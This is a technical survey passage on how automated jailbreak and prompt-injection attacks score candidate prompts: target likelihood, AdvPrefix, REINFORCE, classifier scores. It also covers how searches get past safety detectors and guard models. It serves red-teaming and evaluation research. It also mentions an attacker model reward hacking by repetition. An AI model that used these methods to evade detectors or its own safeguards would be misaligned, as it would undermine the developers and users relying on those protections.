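(1 − α) × (loss of the target string) + α × (perplexity loss of the prompt)

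where α sets how much the search cares about looking fluent. At α = 0.1, nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack worked about as often as the plain request with no attack at all. Cutting the added text from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52%. The search could not satisfy both terms well, and Jain and colleagues blamed the weak optimisers of the time. That seems right in hindsight, because later attackers mostly avoided the conflict by having a language model write the candidates, which makes them fluent from the start.

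### Gradient search and random search

Zou and colleagues' attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds 20 tokens to a request and changes them one at a time. The search uses gradients to shortlist 256 replacements per position, draws 512 of them at random, computes the exact loss for each, and keeps the one with the lowest. The gradients therefore only narrow the options, and the final choice depends on the target string's likelihood. Each run repeats these steps 500 times, which takes about 256,000 loss calculations.

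One of their tests suits the score almost perfectly because the attack had to make the model output an exact string. The strings averaged 16 tokens. The table gives the average final loss and the share of 100 strings reproduced exactly, for their method and three earlier ones.

| Method | Loss, Vicuna-7B | Exact matches | Loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
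| PEZ | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 0.5 | 25% | 0.9 | 3% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 0.1 | 88% | 0.3 | 57% |

A binary oracle would score GBDA and PEZ as equal failures, but PEZ has a slightly lower loss on both models. A lower loss naturally goes with more exact matches, since the two measure nearly the same thing. AutoPrompt uses the same loss and the same number of evaluations per step, but it commits to one position before testing replacements. Its much lower success rate shows that success depends heavily on the search procedure, even when the score is identical.

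Open-ended requests need a different kind of target, because there are many ways to comply. Zou and colleagues targeted an opening that agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a description of the blue kettle", and hoped the model would carry on from there. They rejected a complete answer because it would fit only one request and might not be the answer the model would naturally give. They also rejected the single word "Sure", since a candidate could make it likelier by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt got compliance with 95% of open-ended requests but produced only 25% of the exact strings, so compliance is evidently easier to get from that model than exact control of its output.

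Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used no gradients and targeted a single token. Their random search changes a few neighboring tokens in a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if it raises the log-probability of a word such as "Sure" at the start of the reply. Each run lasts up to 10,000 iterations. The suffix follows a hand-written prompt that tells the model how to begin its answer and to stay on topic, which probably reduces the risk that worried Zou's team.

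The attack was tested on 50 harmful requests, and an attempt counted as a success only when GPT-4, acting as the judge, scored the reply 10 out of 10. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the attack succeeded on all 50 requests. The best earlier method, which used a language model to rewrite the requests persuasively, succeeded on 92% with ten restarts and 46% with one.

The breakdown by component says more about the score than the headline figure does:

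| Target model | Hand-written prompt alone | With random search | With random search from a better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

The "better start" is a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, meaning one where the target token had a higher log-probability. Andriushchenko and colleagues never ran the same search on pass/fail results, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Still, a prompt that succeeds on 0 of 50 requests would give a binary oracle almost nothing to select on, and on Llama-3 the log-probability was enough to guide the search from 0% to 100% success.

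Random search didn't rescue every bad starting point. On GPT-4o, the standard prompt succeeded 0% of the time, and adding random search hardly helped. The team then rewrote the prompt by hand, using the log-probabilities to see which wording worked. The new prompt succeeded 72% of the time before any automated search and 100% after it. On R2D2, a model trained against Zou's attack, the standard prompt with random search and a better starting point reached only 12%. A prompt with a different structure reached 90% on its own and 100% with random search. The team also had to change the target token to "Step" for this prompt, because it called for a different kind of opening. If the target doesn't match how the model would naturally comply, the search raises the likelihood of the wrong string.

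The score can also be noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and the log-probability of the top token still varied by around a tenth. A search that accepts every small increase will therefore sometimes accept one caused by noise, though such a search succeeded on 96% of their requests to GPT-4 Turbo.

### Ranking fluent prompts by loss

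The searches described so far edit tokens. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of loss to guide a language model that writes whole prompts in ordinary English. The search improves a set of written instructions for this attacking model rather than editing the prompts directly.

In each of 15 rounds, the attacking model writes 16 prompts from the current instructions. The search computes each prompt's loss on a target phrase that agrees to the request, then sorts the prompts from lowest loss to highest. A feedback model reads small samples of the sorted prompts and explains what the better ones have in common. Another model uses that explanation to write eight new versions of the instructions. Each version's score is the lowest loss among the prompts it produces, because an attacker needs only one good prompt. The search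 keeps the best 32 versions and can return to an older one if the new ones are worse.

The feedback model receives the prompts in order of loss but without the loss values, because weaker models in early trials couldn't sort prompts correctly when they had the numbers. The method therefore doesn't depend on the size of the loss, and perplexity would have given identical results for the same target.

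On 50 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against Llama-2-7B and 88% against Llama-3-8B. A reply counted as a success only if three experts agreed. PAIR, an older method in which the attacking model revises its prompts without seeing any loss, succeeded 34% and 66% of the time. Against a Llama-3-8B model trained with Circuit Breakers, the attack succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 22% for PAIR, 2% for Zou's attack and 0% for the random search. The loss helped most when the attacking model was weak. With Vicuna-13B writing the prompts, the success rate on Llama-3-8B was 64% for the attack and 20% for PAIR.

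The two methods differ in much more than the loss, so the ablations matter. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B. Only two of its successes (11%) came after the third round, compared with 37% of their own method's. Random search would also produce some late successes, but the average loss fell until about the tenth round, which suggests that the later prompts were better.

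For the Circuit Breakers model, successful attempts had a lower loss on average than failed ones, even though the loss stayed high throughout and none of the successful replies began with the target phrase. Some opened with a refusal and then complied. So a target can be useful for ranking candidates even when the model never writes it. The reason isn't obvious. Presumably whatever makes the model more likely to comply also makes an agreeing opening a little less unlikely, but an average difference in one plot is fairly weak evidence for that.

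The most direct test changed the order in which the feedback model saw the prompts. The team took ten requests that the attack had solved with the correct order, after more than one round. It solved five of them with the order reversed and four with a random order, a difference too small to be meaningful with ten requests. The correct order scores ten out of ten only because the team selected requests it had already solved, and a rerun might have lost a few as well. On the other hand, the team altered only what the feedback model saw. As described, the search still used the loss to decide which instructions to keep, which may explain why it solved as many as it did.

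Sabbaghi's attack also needs far fewer calls than token editing. It uses 240 replies and about 1,900 loss calculations per request. An evaluator should count both, because counting only the replies would understate the calls to the defended model by a factor of nine.

### Target likelihood as a training reward

Nasr and colleagues used target perplexity as a reward in their reinforcement-learning attacks, and against StruQ it was the entire score. An attack passes StruQ's test if it makes the model write a set phrase instead of its proper answer, so the score and the test concern the same few tokens. The attack succeeded in every case.

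An attack on Data Sentinel has to make the model carry out the attacker's task while a second model, the detector, still repeats its secret key. The score was the sum

perplexity of the target string + 1.5 × perplexity of the secret key in the detector

with lower values presumably earning more reward (the paper gives the sum but not the sign). With invented numbers, a candidate that gets perplexities of 4 for the target and 1.1 for the key scores 5.65, and one with 1.5 and 3 scores 6.0. The search would rate the former as better, although its target is much less likely, because it does less to disturb the key. The tasks were sentiment analysis and spam detection, where the right answer is a single label, so here too both halves of the goal were short fixed outputs.

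No fixed string counts as success against the jailbreak defences Circuit Breakers and RPO (a protective prompt found by optimisation), so Nasr and colleagues added a safety score from HarmBench's classifier to the target perplexity. On RPO, this attack reached 98% success, but Greedy Coordinate Gradient reached 96% using the loss alone, so the classifier can't have been essential there.

The two terms in the sum also differ in scale. A classifier's confidence usually lies between 0 and 1, whereas perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit, so a fall in perplexity from 20 to 15 would outweigh any change in the classifier's confidence. Unless the team rescaled one of the terms, which the paper doesn't mention, the classifier would have had little influence until the target was already quite likely. In reinforcement learning the sizes of rewards matter as well as their order, so log-probability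 and perplexity would train the attacker differently, even for a single target.

The paper is inconsistent about how MetaSecAlign was attacked. Its appendix on reinforcement learning lists target perplexity as the score for both StruQ and MetaSecAlign, but the main text and the summary of experiments list MetaSecAlign under the search-based attack, which is where the 96% success rate comes from. That result should therefore not count as evidence for target perplexity.

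Nasr and colleagues dismissed log-probability as "not useful" for their search-based attack but did not explain why. Sabbaghi's results show that it can guide a search in which language models write the candidates, so the attack's goal is a more likely reason than its search method. The attack ran on AgentDojo, where the attacker's text has to get an assistant to make particular tool calls, sometimes several in a row. The assistant can do any amount of reasoning or other work before making them, and each step depends on what the tools returned earlier. A fixed target string can capture only one of those calls, at one point and in one wording. The assistant may give that string a very low probability even when it is about to do what the attacker wants in another way.

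## Why can a likelier target string be a worse attack?

A candidate can make the target string more likely and still be a worse attack when the string is only the opening of a longer reply, because the score doesn't measure what comes after the opening. The score also leaves out every successful reply that starts some other way. When the string is the whole goal, as in the StruQ tests, it is reasonable to choose the candidate that makes it most likely.

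### One opening against all successful replies

Suppose the evaluator tells the chatbot never to describe a kettle and counts any real description as a success. What the evaluator wants to know is the total probability of all the successful replies. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, call this the oracle objective, and no search can compute it, since even a short description has an enormous number of possible wordings. The usual substitute is the probability of one agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is a description of the blue kettle", which takes a single call. The total splits into two parts:

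P(success) = P(opening) × P(success after the opening) + P(success with another opening)

The likelihood score measures P(opening) and nothing else. The table gives invented numbers for two new candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Chance of success after the opening | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Probability of success with another opening | 0 | 0.10 |
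| Total probability of success | 0.015 | 0.112 |

The target opening is 15 times as likely after A, so the search picks A, but B is over seven times as likely to succeed. After A, the chatbot often agrees and then stops, or describes a kettledrum. After B, it rarely uses the target opening but quite often starts with "This kettle" and continues.

A pass/fail score would do better here. If the evaluator sends each candidate 20 times, B succeeds more often than A in about 84% of cases and equally often in 13%. That takes 40 queries instead of the likelihood score's two, but the likelihood score ranks the worse candidate higher every time.

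*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a search against Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model, that raised the probability of the agreeable opening above 60%. The model then completed the reply harmlessly. The paper calls such an objective *inconsistent*, a term from earlier work on adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues. A better value of an inconsistent objective doesn't reliably mean a stronger attack, so even a search that finds the best possible value can fail.

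The likelihood of an opening can still be a good guide if the other parts of the formula stay roughly constant or rise with it. That may be why a lower loss tended to accompany success in Sabbaghi's attack on the Circuit Breakers model.

### What an average hides

The score can be misleading even about whether the model will write the opening. Log-probability and perplexity reduce the token probabilities to one number, and very different patterns can give nearly the same number. Here are three candidates for a 20-token target, again with invented probabilities. The model always writes its most likely token (*greedy decoding*). After G and H, a refusal token has a probability of 0.9 in the first position.

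| Candidate | First target token | Each of the other 19 | Probability of the string | Perplexity | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.0014 | 1.39 | The target |
| G | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 1.41 | A refusal |
| H | 0.002 | 1 | 0.0020 | 1.36 | A refusal |

After F, each target token is the model's most likely next token, so the model writes the whole string. After G or H, it never gets past the first token. Perplexity scores F and G almost the same and ranks H above F, even though only F works.

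A likelier target string can be a worse attack because of greedy decoding. With random sampling, the three candidates produce the target in 0.14%, 0.10% and 0.20% of replies, and the score ranks them correctly.

An unlikely first token also raises perplexity less as the target gets longer. If the first token has probability 0.001 and every later token has probability 1, the perplexity is 3.98 for a 5-token target, 1.41 for 20 tokens and 1.19 for 40, though the model is equally unlikely to start any of them. Targets that repeat the request are especially prone to this because most of their tokens are easy to predict once the sentence has started. A perplexity close to 1 therefore does not prove that the model is about to comply.

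Zhu and colleagues credit Liao and Sun (2024) with noticing this failure in real attacks, where the model never started the target because the loss on the first token stayed high. An evaluator can catch it by checking the first token's probability separately. Andriushchenko's attack avoids it because its target is a single token.

### When the model starts as hoped and still fails

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the model does write the opening. The experiment dates from December 2024 and its models are now old, but it is still a clear test of whether a likelier opening means a better attack. The team ran Zou's attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, with the usual openings and 50 harmful requests against Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, then labelled all 800 replies by hand. A reply counted as a success only if it agreed to the request,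 completed it, and stayed on topic with realistic detail.

About 90% of the attempts failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused outright and usually began with the target, but then gave either an incomplete reply, such as one that stopped after the opening or added a refusal, or an "unfaithful" one, such as a sarcastic answer or one about a video game.

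Lower loss didn't help the attacks. Attempts with a lower final loss drew fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

A stronger search might still have done better. To test this, the team skipped the search, wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, and let the model continue, a technique called *prefilling*. This makes the loss zero, the best score any search could reach. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not significantly higher than the attack's. In the formula, P(opening) was 1, but P(success after the opening) was still low.

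What a model writes after an opening also depends on the prompt, so prefilling the opening can't show exactly what the model would write after the same opening in response to an optimised candidate. The two seem to be related, though, because across the four models, attacks tended to succeed more often when their target had a higher success rate after prefilling.

Zhu and colleagues call a target *misspecified* if the model can produce it without doing what the attacker wants, as happens with candidate A. They call it *overconstrained* if it requires wording that is unnatural for the model, which makes it hard for the search to make the target likely. Candidate B shows a related problem, since most of its successes begin in ways that aren't included in the score.

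The evidence for the second fault is weaker. Llama-3 tends to begin responses with "Here" rather than "Sure", so the team dropped "Sure" from its targets and ran the attack again. The final losses fell, and the main text reports higher success rates, but according to the plot's caption the rates stayed the same or improved slightly.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models either to avoid these openings or to write something different after them. If so, the likelihood of the usual target is an especially poor score for newer models, because developers have deliberately changed how often those models write it or what they write next.

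### Choosing a better string

The method that gives *AdvPrefix* its name keeps the likelihood score and changes the target. Other language models write possible openings for each request, and the method rates each opening in two ways: by its log-probability before any search, and by how often the model's reply succeeds when the evaluator forces that opening, measured over 25 sampled continuations. The combined value is

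log P(opening) + 20 × log(success rate after the opening)

Without the weight of 20, this would be the logarithm of the chance that a reply begins with the opening and succeeds, which is the first part of the earlier formula. The weight shifts the choice strongly towards openings that lead to success. Suppose one opening has a log-probability of −12 and a success rate of 0.3, and another has −30 and 0.9. Their values are −36.1 and −32.1, so the method picks the second, even though it is initially about 66 million times less likely. This is reasonable if the search can make the opening likelier, and Zhu and colleagues suggest favouring success rate even more when the search is strong.

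The method can also aim for any of several openings by adding up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. For example, one candidate might give two acceptable openings probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0001, while another gives both 0.02. The sums are 0.40 and 0.04, so the first candidate rightly wins. Adding up the log-probabilities instead would favour the second candidate, because that score is high only when all the openings are likely. None of the openings may be the beginning of another, or the sum would count some replies twice.

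The paper gives two different headline results for Llama-3, both correct, because it tested two settings. The abstract reports that the attack success rate rose from 14% to 80% when the search wrote the entire prompt. The introduction reports a rise from 16% to 70% when the search could only add a 40-token suffix to the request. The table shows results for one selected opening per request, while the 70% figure comes from using four.

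| What the search could change, Llama-3 | Usual opening | Selected opening |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-token suffix | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| A 40-token suffix | 16.4% | 69.7% |
| The whole prompt, 40 tokens | 14.1% | 79.5% |

Giving the search more freedom raised the success rate by 25 points with the selected opening but hardly changed it in the "usual opening" column. On Gemma-2, the usual opening's success rate fell from 11% with the short suffix to 10% with the long one and 7% with the whole prompt. Longer suffixes generally led to lower losses, so the search was getting better at making the usual opening likely, but this had little to do with whether the attack succeeded.

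Llama-3 is also the most flattering example. On Llama-2, the selected opening raised the success rate with a 40-token suffix from 26% to 39%. And the same judge model both helped to choose the openings and graded the final replies, which could favour the new method. Three other judges also recorded gains on all four models, however, so this probably doesn't explain the result. (The paper's audit of those judges comes up later, under checking results.)

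### A likelihood that rose for the wrong reason

In the StruQ evaluation, the attacker's goal was to make the model output the target string, yet the string's likelihood was still a misleading score at one point. Nasr and colleagues describe a setting in which their attacker could write both the target term and the prompt around it. The attacker quickly learned to repeat a string many times, because repetition makes a language model more likely to echo the string. This raised the score, but the team concluded that it exploited a known bias of language models and provided no meaningful evidence about StruQ's robustness. They call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without solving the problem it stands for.

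They don't explain in detail why the echo is uninformative. It is probably because StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes, and a model that reads "kettle" fifty times and writes it once more is continuing a pattern and may not have obeyed any instruction. An attacker who can also choose the target term can pick one that is easy to echo. If the evaluator fixes the term in advance, the attacker can't do this but can still try repetition.

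The reported 100% success rate against StruQ doesn't seem to depend on this trick, since most of the attacks worked by imitating system-level instructions. The team advises keeping the score as close as possible to real success and reading what the attacker writes during training, because the score alone would have looked like progress.

The formula also helps explain why the team used perplexity against StruQ but dismissed log-probability for its search on AgentDojo. The target string accounts for nearly all of the probability of success against StruQ, while any single string accounts for very little of it on AgentDojo.

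This explanation is an inference, and two practical reasons would also fit. First, the search ran against commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and attackers see log-probabilities only under some threat models. Second, the score went to a language model that writes new candidates, and that model can probably do more with a written comment than with a number like −41.3. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini, comparisons between candidates guided a search better than log-probabilities did.

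### Scoring the model's own replies

Geisler and colleagues estimate the total probability of success from replies the model writes. A judge gives each reply a reward between 0 and 1, and the search looks for the candidate with the highest expected reward. If the reward were the probability that a reply counts as a success, the expected reward would equal P(success), the quantity in the oracle objective.

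Sampling enough replies to every candidate would be far too slow. The method therefore borrows REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning formula from 1992, and adds it to Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Each step works like this:

1. Collect up to four replies for the current candidate and have the judge score them.
2. Give each reply a weight, which is its reward minus the average reward of the others.
3. Propose 512 new candidates and compute how likely each one makes those same replies.
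4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, where

loss = −Σ weight × log P(reply | candidate)

Suppose the four rewards are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Each reply's weight is its reward minus the average of the other three, so the first reply's weight is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The remaining weights are −0.13, −0.27 and −0.40. Candidates now score higher when they make the first reply likelier and the others less likely, especially the last. The score still uses likelihoods, but the target strings change during the search, and their weights depend on whether each reply succeeds. The usual objective is the special case in which the only reply is the standard opening and its reward is fixed at 1.

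If every reply fails, the flat-score problem returns, because equal rewards give weights of zero. Geisler and colleagues subtract a small constant so that the search at least moves away from its current failures. They also keep the standard opening among the four replies, along with the model's most likely reply, one random reply, and the best successful reply found so far, if there is one. The standard opening's reward never drops below 0.5, so the old target still guides the search until something better is found.

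The judge's rewards were nearly always close to 0 or 1, which limited their guidance, so the team also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply to detect partial progress. The loss weights the first token five times as heavily as the 128th, which should make a hidden first-token failure easier to notice.

These choices reduce accuracy, because four hand-picked replies are not a fair sample of what the model would write and the weights change from step to step. Geisler and colleagues concede that their loss is not strictly consistent either, though they find it tracks the attack's progress well.

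The team compared the two objectives on 200 HarmBench requests with a 20-token suffix and 500 steps. The attack success rates were:

| Target model | Likelihood of the usual opening | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Unlike most comparisons between attacks, this one keeps the search procedure almost unchanged, so most of the improvement comes from the objective. The search uses the objective both to propose edits and to choose among them, and a further test on Llama 3 showed that the choosing mattered more. The attack still beat the standard version by a large margin when it proposed edits at random and used REINFORCE only to choose among them. It also worked well when it proposed edits using the gradient of the usual opening and chose among them with REINFORCE.

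Another test varied the replies used in the loss. Adding a random reply to the standard opening did not improve the success rate on Llama 3. Adding the best successful reply so far raised it from 34% to 56%, and adding the model's most likely reply brought it to 73%. The search evidently needed a successful reply written by the model itself, not just a random sample.

### Better strings or better scores?

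Geisler and colleagues also tried openings chosen by AdvPrefix, which makes it possible to compare the two remedies and to combine them.

| Objective | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the usual opening | 35% | 2% |
| Likelihood of an AdvPrefix opening | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE, starting from the usual opening | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE, starting from an AdvPrefix opening | 81% | 48% |

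On plain Llama 3, a better target string works almost as well as REINFORCE. Against Circuit Breakers, neither method does very well alone, but together they reach 48%. This second comparison is a little unfair to AdvPrefix, because its openings were selected for the undefended model.

The abstract's rise from 2% to 50% against Circuit Breakers compares two different sets of requests. The 2% covers the full set. The 50% covers only requests that the attack had solved on the undefended model, because those runs started from that model's replies. On the full set, starting from the usual opening, the figure is 23%. Even so, an evaluator who had tested Circuit Breakers only with the usual opening would have reported a nearly perfect defence.

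In these runs, the judge that supplied the rewards also decided which replies counted as successes, which probably inflates the gains. A second set of experiments used a smaller judge to guide the search and a separate one to test the results. These experiments added REINFORCE to Projected Gradient Descent, an attack that adjusts all the tokens together as continuous values before converting them back to text. On Gemma 1.1 2B, after 128 tokens, the guiding judge counted 96% of attacks as successes, but the test judge counted only 70%. With the usual opening, the figures were 66% and 58%, so the search with REINFORCE partly overfitted to the judge that guided it. The test judge still recorded an improvement on all five models when it read up to 512 tokens, from 56% to 82% on Gemma 1.1 2B but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

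REINFORCE also makes each step much slower. Averaged over the team's runs, a step took 9.4 times as long as in standard Greedy Coordinate Gradient and 33.3 times as long as in standard Projected Gradient Descent. In the slowest case, a step took 13.2 seconds instead of 1.3. Computing the likelihood of long replies for all 512 candidates took 8.9 of those seconds, while the judge took only 0.6. To test whether the old objective would do as well with more computing time, the team ran the standard attack for ten times as many steps. On Llama 3, REINFORCE was still ahead at most time budgets.

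REINFORCE did less well in a later comparison. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), a REINFORCE baseline averaged 52.5% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 48.3% on HarmBench, while the paper's own method reached 100% on both with the same budget. That method returns to a single target string. In each round, it samples new replies from the model, picks the most promising one and searches for a suffix that makes it likelier. If the result holds up, one string may be enough to guide a search, provided the string comes from the model and the search keeps replacing it. But the baseline figures come from the paper that proposes the rival method, and a budget that suits one attack may be too small for another.

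Geisler and colleagues' five models all answer directly, so their results don't show how the objective would work on a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The search uses only the first 128 tokens of each reply, and a reasoning model might not have started its answer by then. Using more of each reply would slow the search. If the time to compute likelihoods grows in proportion to length, 2,000-token replies would take about 140 seconds per step, or 19 hours for a 500-step attack on a single request.

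## What does a safety classifier's score tell the search?

A safety classifier's score comes from a second model, whereas the likelihood of a target string comes from the defended model itself. The score shows how close a candidate is to being blocked if the classifier is part of the defence, and grades the reply if the evaluator runs the classifier outside the defence. An attack on a model with a detector in front of it has to get past the detector and also change what the model does, so the search needs information about both.

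### Inside the defence and outside it

Suppose a detector screens calendar invitations before an assistant summarises them, and the evaluator wants to get the word "marmalade" into the summary. An invitation with a line asking for the word scores 0.97 unsafe, while an ordinary invitation scores 0.01. A search that used only the detector's score would end up deleting the line, leaving an invitation that scores well but contains no attack.

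*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses *p*(*Y* | *X*) for the estimate made by a classifier that checks inputs, where *X* is the user's text and *Y* is the label, safe or unsafe. A classifier that checks replies estimates *p*(*Y* | *X*, *R*), where *R* is the reply. The input classifier's score doesn't depend on *R*, so it would be the same whichever model the detector protects, even one that never follows injected instructions.

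A classifier applied to replies does measure what the model did, but when it is part of a defence, it gives its best score to a refusal. Suppose a chatbot must not describe kettles, an output filter blocks kettle descriptions, and the evaluator's grader counts them as successes. If the filter and the grader are the same classifier with the same threshold, no attack can succeed, because the filter blocks every reply that the grader would count. If they are different classifiers, every recorded success is a reply that the filter allowed and the grader counted. Someone has to read each one, because it could be a kettle description that the filter missed, such as a riddle about a vessel that whistles when the water boils, or a grader error, such as a paragraph about teapots.

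An input detector's score can still correlate with attack success, either positively or negatively. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) distinguish the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. They ran 2,000 injection attacks on each of two open models. The model followed the injection in 800 attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They then measured how well five detection methods separated both successful and failed attacks from harmless inputs. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the two methods with the clearest contrast.

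| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield learns to separate injected prompts from clean ones, and it was better at spotting the attacks that failed. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, and it was better at spotting the attacks that worked. A search against a detector like Attention Tracker faces a conflict, because the shift in attention that makes an attack work also makes it easier to detect. There is less sign of this conflict with PIShield. But all five methods read the model's internal states, and Gupta and Tembey adapted them for the comparison, so the pattern may not hold for the text classifiers that most products use.

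Even a model's own recognition of an attack is separate from how it responds to the attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing assistants, separately records whether a model flags an injection when asked to classify a page and whether it follows the injection while doing a task on that page.

### What 0.999 hides

A classifier usually computes an unbounded number first, the *logit* *z*, and then squashes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

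*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Guard models that answer in words fit the same formula. The evaluator compares the model's probabilities of answering "unsafe" and "safe", and *z* is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. The defence blocks a text when *p* is above a threshold *t*, or equivalently when *z* is above ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)), which is zero when *t* is 0.5.

Squashing the logit into a probability matters most for candidates that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe, which may include most early candidates. In this invented example, a search lowers the logit by 2 every round, and the detector's interface truncates the probability to three decimals.

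| Round | Logit | Probability of "unsafe" | Value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.9999992 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.9999939 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9999546 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9996646 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9975274 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.9820138 | 0.982 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.8807971 | 0.880 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5000000 | 0.500 |

The search makes equal progress in every round, but the displayed value doesn't move until round 4, when more than half the distance to the threshold is already behind it. Until then the search is in the same position as with a pass/fail score and has to choose among the candidates at random. (If the interface rounds instead of cutting off, the first four rows all show 1.000. A displayed 0.999 then means a logit between 6.5 and 7.6, which is a much smaller loss.)

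A search that only ranks candidates works as well with the exact probability as with the logit, because converting logits to probabilities preserves their order. If the search adds the probability to another score or uses it as a reward, however, progress at high logits barely registers. Going from a logit of 14 to 12 lowers the probability by about 0.000005, while going from 2 to 0 lowers it by 0.38. Almost any second term in the sum would outweigh the first of those changes.

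An evaluator who runs a copy of the detector can avoid the problem by reading the logit directly. Recording the probability of "safe" in scientific notation works nearly as well, since 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁶ are easy to tell apart. Computers store numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near one, so in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of "unsafe" rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17.

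Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are a harder case. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were zero or one. When the threshold was set to limit false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. A version that gave only a label had much smoother scores. Reading the logits may not help much with a reasoning guard, because its written reasoning has presumably determined the verdict before it gives one. The evaluator could run the guard several times and count the unsafe verdicts, but that again requires repeated queries.

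Saturation differs from poor *calibration*, where the probabilities don't match how often the classifier is right. A search can still work with poor calibration if the scores rank candidates well. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model in the outside role, detecting failures in another system's behaviour. In one test, attackers tried to make a chatbot write "access granted" without the right code. The detector ranked successes above failures very well, with an AUROC of 0.953. But half of the real successes scored 0.40 or lower, so with a cut-off of 0.5 its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.095. These scores would guide a search well, but applying the 0.5 cut-off to them would give a badly wrong attack success rate.

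When a detector is part of a defence, the troublesome error is a real attack that scores near zero. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies this failure in released prompt-injection detectors. If the first candidates already score 0.01, the detector's score can no longer guide the search, and all the remaining effort should focus on the model's behaviour. The same paper stresses that an indirect injection should be scored inside its host document, because scoring the instruction alone measures something else. An evaluator who gives the detector the marmalade line without the invitation could therefore guide the search with the wrong score.

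### Passing the detector and doing the task

Three candidates show why it matters how the search combines the two requirements. Candidate A gets past the detector with probability 0.95 and makes the model do the task with probability 0.02. Candidate B has probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50. Candidate C always makes the model do the task when nothing blocks it, but the detector always blocks it.

| Candidate | Passes the detector | Does the task | Sum | Product |
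|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.019 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the two events are independent, the product is the chance of doing both. By that measure B is ten times as good as A and C is useless, but the sum ranks B last.

These pass probabilities differ from the detector's confidence. A detector normally gives the same text the same verdict every time, so with a threshold of 0.5, a text that scores 0.40 always passes. A pass probability of 0.40 arises when something varies between trials, such as the invitation in which the evaluator tests a line, or the model's replies if the classifier scores those.

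Weighting the sum doesn't fix the problem. Suppose the score is *w* × (pass) + (task), where *w* is the weight on passing. B beats A only if *w* is below 0.87 and beats C only if *w* is above 1.25, so no single weight puts B first. Whatever the weight, a high value on one requirement can make up for a zero on the other, but a real attack has to meet both. An attack can still succeed with a weighted sum, as Nasr's did against Data Sentinel.

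The product can't rank candidates if the interface shows an unsafe score of 1.000 for all of them and the search computes the pass value as one minus that score. Every product is then zero, and the search goes back to choosing at random.

Independence is a strong assumption too. The exact formula is

P(both) = P(pass) × P(task, given that it passed)

The separate probabilities only show that B's chance of doing both is between 0 and 0.40. An output filter that works well blocks the very replies in which the model did the task. In the worst case, the 40% of B's replies that pass are all refusals, so B never succeeds and A, at up to 0.02, could be the better attack. An evaluator should therefore measure task success among the tries that passed. Where tries that do both are fairly common, counting them directly is simpler and safer than using any formula.

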